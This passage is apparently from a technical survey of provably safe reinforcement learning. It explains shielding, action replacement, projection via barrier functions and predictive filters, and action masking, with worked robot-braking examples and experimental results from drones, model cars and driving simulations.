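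The program combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the system. Each game state pairs one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment chooses the next observation, then the system chooses an action. The system loses if the play reaches an error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, including one that stands for all errors and one for all behaviour outside the abstraction.

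To solve the game, the program starts with all states except the error state. It deletes every state where, for some observation, no action leads to a remaining state. Each deletion can make other states unsafe, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the system can avoid errors forever. The shield allows an action exactly when the resulting game state is in W.

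The tank's shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. It also keeps the valve open until the tank contains 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve is allowed to open again. Both thresholds come from solving the game and are not stated in the requirements.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids only the actions it must, given the abstraction. For any forbidden action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and all observations so far. In this environment, the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment may be safer than the constructed one, so a coarse abstraction can still rule out harmless actions.

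### Before or after the agent

Both placements of the shield use the same winning region W, and only the last step of the construction differs. A shield placed before the agent (masking) lists all actions that lead into W, then updates its state using the agent's choice.

A shield placed after the agent (replacement) passes on the agent's proposed action if it leads into W and otherwise outputs a fixed safe alternative, which the designer may choose arbitrarily. In a refined version, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one, using its own alternative only if the whole list is unsafe. This lets the agent influence the substitute, but the designer has to decide in advance how many actions the agent ranks.

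The main drawback of this method is the large number of states, because the sizes of the two automata multiply. The tank game has 600 states apart from the two special ones. A shield for two such tanks would need 600² = 360,000 states, and one for three tanks would need 216 million. The agent may also have to observe the shield's state, since the valve's permitted settings depend on when it last moved.

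However, the shield needs only the information relevant to the requirement. In the submarine video game *Seaquest*, the agent received colour images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up. Shield synthesis took at most two seconds for the tank, two grid worlds and a simple driving simulation.

These are small problems. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that the complexity of synthesis restricts this method to discrete states and actions. The driving simulation had continuous positions and headings, but its shield received only a coarse signal showing which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

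### Switching at the border of the safe set

For continuous systems, the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V gives both a safe set and a replacement action. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) lets the agent act freely while V(s) > 0 and switches to the optimal safe controller once V reaches zero. This controller takes the action that maximises the rate of change of V under the worst disturbance.

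This rule tests the state rather than the proposed action. Testing the state is enough in continuous time, because the system can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary.

On level ground the robot has V = d − v²/8 = 2.5, so the rule allows the proposed acceleration of +1. The robot accelerates for 0.32 seconds, until it is 5 m from the wall and needs exactly 5 m to stop. It then brakes fully. A controller that checked V only once per second would miss this moment and crash, so it would have to test the state that follows the action instead of the current state.

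Fisac and colleagues tested the rule on a quadrotor that had to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. Their model had two state dimensions, height and vertical speed, and allowed for unknown accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. They computed V beforehand and stored it in a table.

The learning algorithm started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, and the quadrotor went into free fall. At the border of the safe set, the safe controller commanded full thrust and the quadrotor levelled off just above the floor. For the next few seconds control switched rapidly between the safe controller and the learning algorithm, which regained control whenever the quadrotor moved slightly inside the safe set. The algorithm had little success at first, and the switching also slowed its learning. The quadrotor never hit the floor, and after about 40 seconds the algorithm managed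 to make it climb. After 60 seconds it roughly followed its target heights.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids the huge table that V requires in high dimensions by simulating a backup policy during operation. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the state that the proposed action would lead to.
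2. From there, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set without first leaving the permitted states, the system executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if it passes this test. If the system starts in the invariant set, its current state is always recoverable, so the backup policy can take over at any time. The computation grows linearly with N. The program can also stop early and treat the state as unrecoverable without endangering the system.

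The test rejects +1, so the robot brakes at −4 for one second. If the policy then proposes +0.4, the test accepts it, so the policy can regain control before the robot stops.

The backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy brings the system to a safe resting point, such as standing upright for a walking robot, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. With the equilibrium policy alone, only the resting points would be recoverable, so the robot could never move. Like the neural network in Yun and colleagues' method, the recovery policy needs no separate proof, because the simulation checks it in each situation. Where there is no obvious recovery policy, such as braking, Bastani proposes training one by reinforcement learning.

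Some resting points are unstable, such as a pole balanced upright on a cart. They require a feedback controller and a surrounding region in which that controller provably works. Bastani's method for finding this region assumes polynomial dynamics. For other systems, it uses local approximations, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

A single simulation also can't prove that a system with random disturbances is safe. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends model predictive shielding to such systems. Goodall (2026) objects in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that this extension relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee. Goodall's own shield learns the dynamics from data and guarantees safety only with a chosen probability.

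### Substitutes that serve the task

A backup policy usually ignores the task. If an obstacle stands between a vehicle and its goal, braking prevents a collision but may leave the vehicle stopped there indefinitely. Banerjee and colleagues call the resulting loss "recovery regret". In a state where the shield intervenes, it is the difference between the best return the agent could achieve and the best return it can still achieve after the backup action. They average this difference over the states the agent visits.

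Their method, dynamic model predictive shielding, keeps Bastani's test but uses a planner to find the substitute. When the test rejects a proposal, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is the agent's learned estimate of the return beyond the planning horizon n. Every state along the planned path has to be recoverable. The system executes only the first action and then starts again with a new proposal from the policy. If the planner finds no plan, the ordinary backup policy acts. A bad estimate Q can therefore make the vehicle slower but not unsafe.

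Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the recovery regret is at most proportional to γⁿ, where n is the horizon. This bound is weak for short horizons. Their experiments used a horizon of five steps, and with γ = 0.99, for example, γ⁵ is still 0.95.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method. They included eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, such as reaching a goal inside rotating circular walls with narrow openings. Averaged over the published results for these tasks, the new shield intervened 21.3 times per episode and the ordinary one 90.4 times, a reduction of 76 percent. (The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match its results for the individual tasks.) The average return was 11.9 with the new shield and 7.3 with the ordinary one.

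The benefit of planning varied greatly between tasks. With a single rotating wall and a vehicle that could accelerate in any direction, both methods achieved a return of 11.6. With two thick walls, the same vehicle achieved 13.0 with planning and −0.9 without it. The ordinary backup policy pushed the vehicle back out of the first opening each time, and in most runs the vehicle never got past that opening.

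Planning took about 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised code, which is too slow for a fast vehicle. The method also requires an exact model without random disturbances.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* uses planning to choose replacement actions for agents in small grid worlds. Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that stores an estimated return for every state and action in a table, and also trains on simulated moves from a model of the environment. The shield intervenes if the agent's policy would become unsafe within the next N steps. It copies the table entries for nearby states and updates the copy through simulated moves, replacing any unsafe move with a safe one. The agent then chooses its next action from the updated copy. A final check replaces that action if it is unsafe, so the safety guarantee does not depend on the planning.

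In one test, new obstacles blocked the agent's learned path. An ordinary shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" left the agent stuck forever. With the predictive shield, the agent reached the goal in 6 percent more steps than the shortest path at N = 1 and 5 percent more at N = 2. Computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

In another test, a closed gate opened at the third time step. The ordinary shield was optimal because the agent waited, while the predictive shield with N = 1 needed 6 percent more steps than the optimum. A detour would have been faster if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later. Stopping can therefore be a good substitute action when the obstruction is brief, but a fixed rule cannot distinguish a brief obstruction from a permanent one.

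### Abrupt braking, safety margins and earlier intervention

A common criticism of replacement is that it intervenes late and abruptly. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sudden braking and high motor torques are uncomfortable for people and strain the hardware. A full stop also delays the robot, because it has to start moving again. According to the study of Dyna-Q, late interventions can also make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe set, as Fisac's quadrotor did.

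When they intervene, Fisac and colleagues use the action that raises V the most, because the model may be wrong. They acknowledge that projection would in principle be sufficient, since any action that keeps V from falling below zero preserves safety. For every α ≥ 0, the safe controller can keep the system within the states where V ≥ α, provided the assumed limits on the disturbance hold at that set's border, even if they are wrong elsewhere. A system with a higher V has more such borders between itself and failure, and it stays safe if the model is correct along any one of them.

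In the robot example, this margin can matter a lot after just one second. At −4, the robot then needs 0.5 m to stop and has 2.5 m to spare. At −3, the average random action, it has about 1.4 m to spare, and at −2, which projection would choose, it has 0 m.

Suppose the brakes achieve only 3.8 m/s² instead of 4. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, it is then 2 m from the wall at 4 m/s and needs 2.1 m to stop, so it crashes. If it brakes fully for that second, it is 2.9 m away at 2.2 m/s and needs only about 0.6 m to stop.

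This margin is a benefit beyond the guarantee. If φ had allowed for weaker brakes, it would have rejected −2, and projection would also have been safe. The margin also varies with the state. At 2 m from the wall and 4 m/s, −4 is the only safe action, so the failsafe controller cannot brake any harder and leaves no spare distance.

Thumm and colleagues reduce abrupt interventions by changing some actions before the failsafe controller has to act. In their system, each of the agent's actions lasts for several time steps, and a safety check runs at every step, so the controller can interrupt an action partway through. Suppose the agent proposes an acceleration of +1 for one second and a check runs every 0.1 seconds. Each check covers only the next 0.1 seconds of acceleration followed by full braking. The action passes the first three checks but fails the one at 0.3 seconds, and the failsafe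 controller switches the acceleration from +1 to −4.

The new method, proactive replacement, also checks the whole action followed by the failsafe manoeuvre before the action starts, so it rejects +1 at once. The program then draws random actions until one passes, which for the robot means any value between −4 and −2. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it executes a neutral action, such as zero acceleration. For the robot, zero would still trigger the failsafe controller partway through the second. The robot stays safe because the checks at every time step continue.

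Thumm and colleagues tested the method in OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and in a task where a robot works near a person. They report high task performance with few failsafe interventions and no safety violations.

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the failsafe controller acts, but the size of the penalty is hard to set. In one Safety Gym task, a penalty of 0.01 did not reduce the interventions, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid them but perform worse at its task.

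Proactive replacement needs no such penalty, but it sometimes changes actions unnecessarily. The early check has to predict where moving obstacles could be at the end of the action, and the range of possible positions grows with time. If an obstacle then moves elsewhere, the early check may have rejected an action that checks at each time step would have allowed to finish.

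## Action projection

Action projection executes the safe action closest to the agent's proposal a. To find it, a program solves the problem

minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1.

If the agent's proposed action is safe, its distance to the safe action set is zero and the system executes it unchanged. In theory the projection always has a solution, because the safe action set is never empty.

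With a single action, projection moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest end of the safe interval. For the robot 7 m from the wall at 6 m/s, every proposal above −2 becomes −2. With several actions, the result also depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by braking, steering or both, and the safety condition is braking + steering ≥ 1. If the policy proposes neither and changes to both count equally, projection returns 0.5 for each. If the designer gives squared changes in braking four times the weight, it returns 0.2 for braking and 0.8 for steering.

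The verification method determines the form of the constraint φ = 1, and with it how hard the problem is to solve.

### Barrier functions and quadratic programs

For control-affine systems, whose equations of motion have the form ds/dt = m(s) + b(s)a, the condition on a barrier function h is

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

In a given state, everything except a is a known number, so the condition has the form p · a ≥ q. Minimising the squared distance to the proposal under linear inequalities is a quadratic program. If the action has no limits, a formula gives the solution:

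ã = a + p · max(0, q − p · a) / |p|².

The correction moves the action in the direction that raises dh/dt fastest, by just enough to meet the condition. For the robot with h = d − v²/8 and α(h) = h, p is −1.5 and q is 3.5. The proposed action +1 makes p times the action −1.5, which is 5 below q, so the formula returns 1 − 1.5 · 5/2.25 ≈ −2.33.

In discrete time, the condition may not be linear in the action. For the robot, it contains the square of the next speed. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the problem is still convex when the dynamics are linear and the barrier function is concave, as they are for the robot, but it may not be convex in general.

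Cutting the formula's result back to the actuators' limits can violate the condition. Suppose the outputs of three motors, each between −1 and 1, must add up to at least 2.4, and the policy proposes (0.9, 0, 0). The formula adds 0.5 to each and returns (1.4, 0.5, 0.5). Cutting the first motor back to 1 reduces the sum to 2. The correct projection is (1, 0.7, 0.7).

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes such projections exactly for one barrier condition and separate limits on each actuator. If the proposed action respects the limits, the algorithm fixes every actuator that reaches its limit and spreads the remaining correction over the others. It never has to release a fixed actuator, so n actuators need at most n rounds. A solution exists only if the condition holds when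 every actuator is set to its most helpful limit, which can be checked beforehand. The three motors can reach a sum of 3, so a requirement of 2.4 is feasible and one of 3.2 is not.

With 32 actuators, the median computing time was under 0.06 milliseconds, compared with more than 0.5 milliseconds for general-purpose solvers. Autenrieb and colleagues also simulated an aircraft whose angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had to stay below 0.24 radians. The controller's target rose to 0.39 radians. The angle reached 0.412 radians without the filter. With the filter, it stayed within the limit at every recorded instant. The filter changed the command in 1,088 of 2,200 steps.

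### Predictive filters and shrinking horizons

A predictive safety filter projects the proposal onto the set of actions from which a plan into a terminal set exists:

minimise |a − a₀|² over the actions a₀, …, a_N−1,

subject to s₀ = s and sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ), with every state in S_s, every action in A and the last state s_N in the terminal set.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) describes this as a special case of model predictive control, a technique that plans several steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. The filter's objective contains only the first action, so the rest of the plan can be as harsh as the limits allow. With a two-second horizon, the robot's plan is −2 followed by −4, which keeps the first action close to the proposal by postponing the hard braking.

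*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) specifies what the filter does when it finds no plan of length N. It solves the problem again with horizon N − 1. If the model is exact, this shorter problem has a solution, because the remainder of the previous plan still leads into the terminal set. If the filter fails again, it shortens the horizon to N − 2, and so on, until the system reaches the terminal set and a terminal controller takes over. Each shorter problem still keeps the first action as close as possible to the agent's current proposal, so the agent retains some influence, which it would lose if the system replayed the stored plan.

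Wabersich and Zeilinger tested a version of the filter for uncertain models on a simulated pendulum. The agent had to swing it from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set contained slow movements near the hanging position, so the filter accepted an action only if the pendulum could swing back down within 20 steps. To allow for model errors, the filter tightened the limits with each predicted step, by 2 percent at the first and about 38 percent at the twentieth. After eight episodes the agent brought the pendulum upright without violating a limit, while the same learning policy violated limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the learned model improved. Because the model came from data, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

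### Reachable sets as functions of the action

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, compute the reachable set for all available actions at once and keep track of which part belongs to which action. They describe each action by factors α between −1 and 1. For the robot, a = 4α. If it accelerates at 4α for one second and then brakes fully, its distance from the wall when it stops is

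−3.5 − 8α − 2α².

This is at least zero for α ≤ −0.5, which is the familiar limit a ≤ −2. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the expression gains a term 0.1β, with β unknown but between −1 and 1. The agent chooses α but not β, so the condition has to hold for the worst case, β = −1. The condition is then −3.6 − 8α − 2α² ≥ 0, which permits accelerations up to about −2.07.

A set written this way is a polynomial zonotope. Its formula can include powers and products of the factors, such as α², so the set can have curved boundaries, unlike an ordinary zonotope. For nonlinear dynamics, the program approximates the equations of motion by polynomials and adds the approximation error to the β terms.

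Obstacles with several faces make the optimisation harder. A car avoids a parked truck if it stays to the left of it, to the right, in front or behind, so only one of four inequalities has to hold. Representing this choice with binary variables produces a mixed-integer program, which can take far longer to solve than a quadratic program. Every obstacle adds such a choice for each time interval in which the reachable set touches it. Replacing the polynomial constraints with linear ones or merging similar constraints can save time. Both shortcuts exclude some safe actions but never admit an unsafe one.

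Like other forms of reachability analysis, the basic method guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon. To extend the guarantee, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest either switching to a failsafe planner when the program finds no safe trajectory or requiring every plan to end at a safe standstill.

### Four tasks, from a model car to a drone

| Task | State dimensions | Planning horizon | Average time to solve the projection |
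|---|---|---|---|
| F1TENTH model car | 5 | 2 s | 0.14 s |
| Simulated road traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 0.043 s |
| Simulated drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 0.004 s |
| Simulated drone in a tunnel | 10 | 3 s | not reported |

The F1TENTH car, a race car 51 cm long, was the only physical system tested. Kochdumper and colleagues recorded its movements to find bounds for the disturbances and measurement errors in their model. They trained the agent without a safeguard on four maps similar to the test course. On the real course, the agent drove into an obstacle without projection, but avoided it and reached the goal when projection ran on the car's own computer. The method can therefore run on modest hardware, but the demonstration covered only one course.

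The traffic task, which had moving unsafe regions, used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning problems for autonomous cars. A prediction program computed all the space that other vehicles could occupy while obeying traffic rules. The unprotected agent collided in 10 scenarios and reached its goal in 1,907. With projection, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 1,925. Merging similar constraints reduced the solving time to 0.035 seconds, but the agent reached its goal in one fewer scenario. Since the unprotected agent already avoided collisions in 99.5 percent of scenarios, the test is weak evidence of how well projection works with a poor policy.

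In the vertical plane, the drone had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. One agent trained with projection, one with a penalty for violations and one without information about the region. Only the agent trained with projection stayed out of the region throughout training. It and the uninformed agent each needed about 400,000 training steps. The agent trained with the penalty needed 2 million and still violated the constraint afterwards. Adding projection to the uninformed agent after training also kept it safe, but it flew less smoothly than the agent trained with projection. The solver was fast here because the safe region was convex and required no either-or choices.

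The tunnel task compared exact projection with a 2021 method by Shao and colleagues, which tries random actions and keeps the closest safe one. The drone flew through 100 tunnels with randomly placed boxes, and both safeguards had to intervene in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The average correction with exact projection was 1.13 m/s, only 7 percent smaller than the 1.22 m/s with sampling. Kochdumper and colleagues expect sampling to do worse in larger action spaces, but the action space in this experiment had only three dimensions.

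### When the closest safe action leads nowhere

Kochdumper and colleagues argue that small corrections improve the agent's chance of completing its task. This is plausible if the proposed manoeuvre needs only a slight change. But if an obstacle blocks the manoeuvre altogether, the closest safe trajectory may be to drive up to the obstacle and stop.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, address this problem for policies that propose several manoeuvres at once. In their simulated car park, the policy predicts one trajectory to each of four parking spaces and gives each a weight. The filter treats these predictions as a probability distribution with a peak for each manoeuvre. Among all trajectories that satisfy the constraints, it looks for the one that minimises

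−log(w₁N₁(x) + … + w₄N₄(x)),

where Nₘ(x) is the probability density of trajectory x under manoeuvre m, and wₘ is the manoeuvre's weight. If a wall blocks the likeliest manoeuvre, a trajectory close to another peak can score better than stopping at the wall.

Jun and Joa compared this filter with an ordinary predictive filter that followed the most likely manoeuvre. A third method filtered all four manoeuvres separately and executed the one with the best predicted return. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached a parking space.

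| Filter | Wall, 1 s horizon | Wall, 2 s horizon | No wall, 1 s horizon | No wall, 2 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest manoeuvre only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Four separate filters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Combined distribution | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filtered cars collided. With the longer horizon and no wall, the ordinary filter had a slightly higher return than the new one, so the new objective helps mainly when the first choice is blocked or the horizon is short. The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step with four manoeuvres, within the simulation's 100-millisecond time step.

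Jun and Joa's filter had zero collisions in experiments with stationary obstacles. However, it had no terminal set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that it does not guarantee that the problem remains solvable, so the result is not a hard guarantee against collisions.

### When the solver finds no safe action

If the robot executes −2, one second later it is 2 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, and full braking is the only safe action. If a rounding error then raises the stored speed to 4.000001 m/s, the computed stopping distance exceeds 2 m by a thousandth of a millimetre, and no permitted acceleration satisfies the constraint. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes for barrier functions, a filter whose problem has no solution returns no action, so the robot would receive no braking command when it needs to brake.

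In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues encountered cases where small numerical errors made the projection problem infeasible. Autenrieb and colleagues measured how often a general-purpose solver fails on problems that do have a solution. One common type of solver failed on 7 of 1,920, and all seven were close to the limit of what the actuators could achieve.

Sometimes the safety filter has no solution because the designer chose a barrier function that requires more control than the actuators can deliver. For linear systems with linear safety functions, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programs to certify in advance that the filter has a solution throughout a region of states.

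The most direct remedy is a backup that is ready before the solver starts, such as the rest of the previous plan or a failsafe controller. Autenrieb and colleagues also check the solver's answer using interval arithmetic, which rounds outwards so that the true value always lies within the computed bounds. The check can confirm that an action satisfies the constraint, prove that no action does, or leave the case unresolved. If it cannot confirm the answer, the program can try setting each actuator to its most helpful limit, which for the robot is full braking. In practice, projection therefore needs the same kind of backup as action replacement.

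Many filters instead relax the constraint to p · a + ξ ≥ q and add a penalty for the slack ξ ≥ 0. A solution then always exists, but a step with positive slack has no safety guarantee. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems a sufficiently large linear penalty keeps the slack at zero whenever the original problem has a solution. With a purely quadratic penalty, a very small violation adds almost nothing to the objective, so the solver may return an action with positive slack even when a safe action exists.

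Predictive filters can use slack variables to recover from states where their planning problem has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem, with relaxed constraints, that can be solved at every step. Solutions to this second problem steer the system back towards the states where the original filter works.

### Repeated projection to the border

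The robot has no choice after executing −2 because projection has brought it to the border of the safe set. By making only the mildest correction in the first second, projection forces the robot to brake fully afterwards, which keeps it on the border until it stops. Krasowski and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments. Projection often left a small safe action set for the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could make it very small.

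The border of the safe set is also where model errors are most harmful. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies barrier filters that use a learned model and a safety margin for its errors. It shows that an error larger than the margin matters only in steps where the action barely satisfies the constraint. A policy that stays well inside the safe set can be safe with a poor model, but one that operates on the border needs the margin to cover the error at almost every step.

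Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point inside the safe action set, at a distance from its boundary that the agent could learn. If the robot executes an acceleration of −2.5 m/s² instead of −2 m/s², one second later it is 2.25 m from the wall, moving at 3.5 m/s, and can choose any acceleration in [−4, −2.67] m/s².

A barrier condition that intervenes earlier has a similar effect. With the discrete-time condition and α(r) = r/2, projection returns −2.90 m/s² in the first second. If the agent then proposes another unsafe acceleration, projection returns −2.61 m/s², so the robot brakes at a nearly constant rate instead of at 2 m/s² and then 4 m/s².

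Margins also use up some of the actuators' power. Kushwaha and Biron divide the largest change the actuators can make to the barrier value in one step, measured from the middle of their range, by the margin. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. Their filter still worked on a task with a ratio of 1.38, but it failed on one with 0.91, where the margin was larger than the change the actuators could make.

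### Where projection is the natural choice

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection based on their experiments, citing solver failures, complex implementation and frequent interventions. They make an exception for engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. These engineers already have safety constraints in a form that a solver can use, so they only need to change the objective to minimize the distance from the agent's proposed action.

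Projection also suits a controller that is usually right and needs occasional small corrections, such as the driving agent in the CommonRoad scenarios. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the controller may be a person, such as a student driver whom the filter overrules only when necessary. If the filter instead braked fully after every slight steering error, the car would be almost impossible to drive.

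## Action masking: choosing only from the safe action set

Masking requires more verification than replacement or projection, because a function η(s) has to compute the safe action set, or a large part of it, before the agent acts. If η leaves out a safe action, the agent can never try it, even if it is the best one available.

### Masking a finite list of actions

If the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, η runs φ on each one, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the list. Six motors with ten settings each, for example, give a million combinations to check. A short list takes less time to check but may not contain a good action. Krasowski and colleagues suspect this happened in a 2022 driving comparison by Wang, where a masked agent with only three actions reached its goal less often than an agent with continuous actions and projection.

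The mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so they add up to one again.

Suppose the robot is 7 m from the wall, moving at 6 m/s on level ground, and can choose among four accelerations, of which −4 and −2 m/s² are safe. The table compares the action probabilities under each correction.

| Acceleration | Original policy | Masking | Failsafe replacement | Random replacement | Projection |
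|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only masking preserves the policy's relative preference among the safe actions: −2 remains twice as likely as −4.

Some algorithms learn a table or network Q(s, a) that estimates the return after taking action a in state s. With a mask, the agent explores by drawing uniformly from the safe action set, and otherwise takes the safe action with the highest estimate. After each step, it corrects Q(s, a) in proportion to the error

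r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), with the maximum over a′ in A_φ(s′).

Ordinary Q-learning computes its target from the maximum over all actions in the next state, while the masked version uses only the safe ones. If the robot executes −2, it is 2 m from the wall at 4 m/s, where only −4 is safe. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the estimates in the new state are 2 for −4 and 8 for +2. The masked target is 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8, while the ordinary one is 1 + 0.9 · 8 = 8.2. Because the mask prevents the agent from trying +2 in that state, experience there could never correct the estimate of 8, and the ordinary target would spread the error to earlier states.

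### When no listed action is safe

The safety proof guarantees that a verified action always exists, but this action may not be on the agent's list. If the list contains only −2, 0 and +2, but φ relies on the robot being able to brake at −4 afterwards, the check can accept −2 even though −4 will be the only safe action one second later. At that point, the mask removes every action on the list, and rescaling the action probabilities divides by zero.

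If the mask leaves no action, a failsafe controller has to act, so the method temporarily becomes action replacement. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing agent that hands over to adaptive cruise control in this situation. Alternatively, the designer can include the failsafe action in the action list so that the mask always leaves at least one option.

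### Taking the mask away after training

An agent that trains with a mask gets no practice in recognising forbidden actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues tested this in computer games where many actions work only in certain places (*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2026). In *Craftax*, for example, the agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. Their mask removes both useless and catastrophic actions. With their largest network, the agent's average return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when they took the mask away.

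Without a mask, the agent learns that "descend" fails almost everywhere, and because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the action also becomes less likely on staircases the agent has not reached yet. In *Craftax*, the probability of descending on staircases fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The unmasked agent eventually recovered and reached a return of 43.9, close to the masked agent's result. On a simpler version of the game, it did slightly better than the masked agent, with 19.2 against 18.9. Masking therefore mostly sped up learning in these games.

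### Rescaling one box into another

Krasowski and colleagues found masking only for discrete actions in the literature, so they proposed a continuous version that compresses the full action range into the safe one:

ã = min(A_φ) + (a − min(A)) · (max(A_φ) − min(A_φ)) / (max(A) − min(A)).

With several actions, the formula applies to each one separately. For the robot, it turns +1 into −2.75, but it also changes proposals that were already safe. A proposal of −2 becomes −3.5, and the policy must propose +4 to brake at −2. The policy's output is now a position within the safe range rather than an acceleration. Projection does not change safe proposals, so it is better suited to a policy trained without a safeguard.

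The formula requires both sets to be boxes with sides parallel to the axes and a common centre. This can exclude most of the safe actions when the safe range of one action depends on the value of another. Suppose a car's braking and steering each range from 0 to 1, and their sum must be at least 1. The safe action set is a triangle that fills half of the square. The largest box inside the triangle covers only half of it, and the largest one with the same centre as the square is the single point (0.5, 0.5).

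Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues encountered this limitation in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) with a simulated quadrotor. The sum of its two thrusts controls vertical movement and their difference controls rotation. When the team restricted the safe action set to a box, the solver often found no solution.

### Rays, generators and truncated distributions

Stolz and colleagues developed three masks for more general convex sets. They call the permitted actions "relevant" because a designer may also want to exclude actions that are safe but useless. The masks guarantee safety only if a verifier has shown that every permitted action is safe.

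The **ray mask** pulls each proposal towards the centre c of the safe action set:

ã = c + (a − c) · λ_safe / λ_all,

where λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from c to the edge of the safe action set and to the edge of the full action space, both in the direction of a. For the robot, c is −3. In the direction of +1, the safe set ends after 1 m/s² and the full range after 7, so the mask returns −3 + 4/7 ≈ −2.43. It accepts any convex set whose centre and boundary points a program can compute. For a zonotope, finding a boundary point means solving a linear program, and the computation grows polynomially with the number of action dimensions.

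The **generator mask** requires the safe action set to be a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G. The agent chooses a vector β with entries between −1 and 1, and the program computes the action c + Gβ. This takes only a matrix multiplication, and the computation time grows quadratically with the number of action dimensions. The number of generators has to be the same in every state because it determines how many outputs the policy network has. A zonotope usually has more generators than dimensions, so different values of β can produce the same action.

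The **distributional mask** extends the mask for discrete actions to continuous ones. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe action set and rescales the rest, so safe actions keep their relative probabilities. If the robot's policy is a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 2, only 6 percent of its probability lies in the safe range between −4 and −2, so the mask multiplies the density there by about 16.5.

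When an action has several dimensions, there is generally no formula for sampling from the truncated distribution. Stolz and colleagues instead use a random walk inside the safe action set, taking N³ steps for N action dimensions, which is 8 steps for two dimensions and 216 for six.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, modified the ray mask so that it changes safe proposals less. Their hyperbolic version places the action at a distance from the centre of

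λ_safe · tanh(|a − c| / λ_safe) / tanh(λ_all / λ_safe).

Near zero, tanh is almost equal to its input, and it levels off at 1 as the input grows. So safe proposals near the centre barely move, and distant unsafe ones land close to the edge of the safe set, almost where projection would put them. The table shows the results for the robot. The generator mask matches the box formula here if β is the proposal divided by 4.

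| Proposal | Projection | Box or generator mask | Ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −2.75 | −2.43 | −2.00 |
| −2 | −2 | −3.50 | −2.86 | −2.24 |
| −2.5 | −2.5 | −3.63 | −2.93 | −2.54 |
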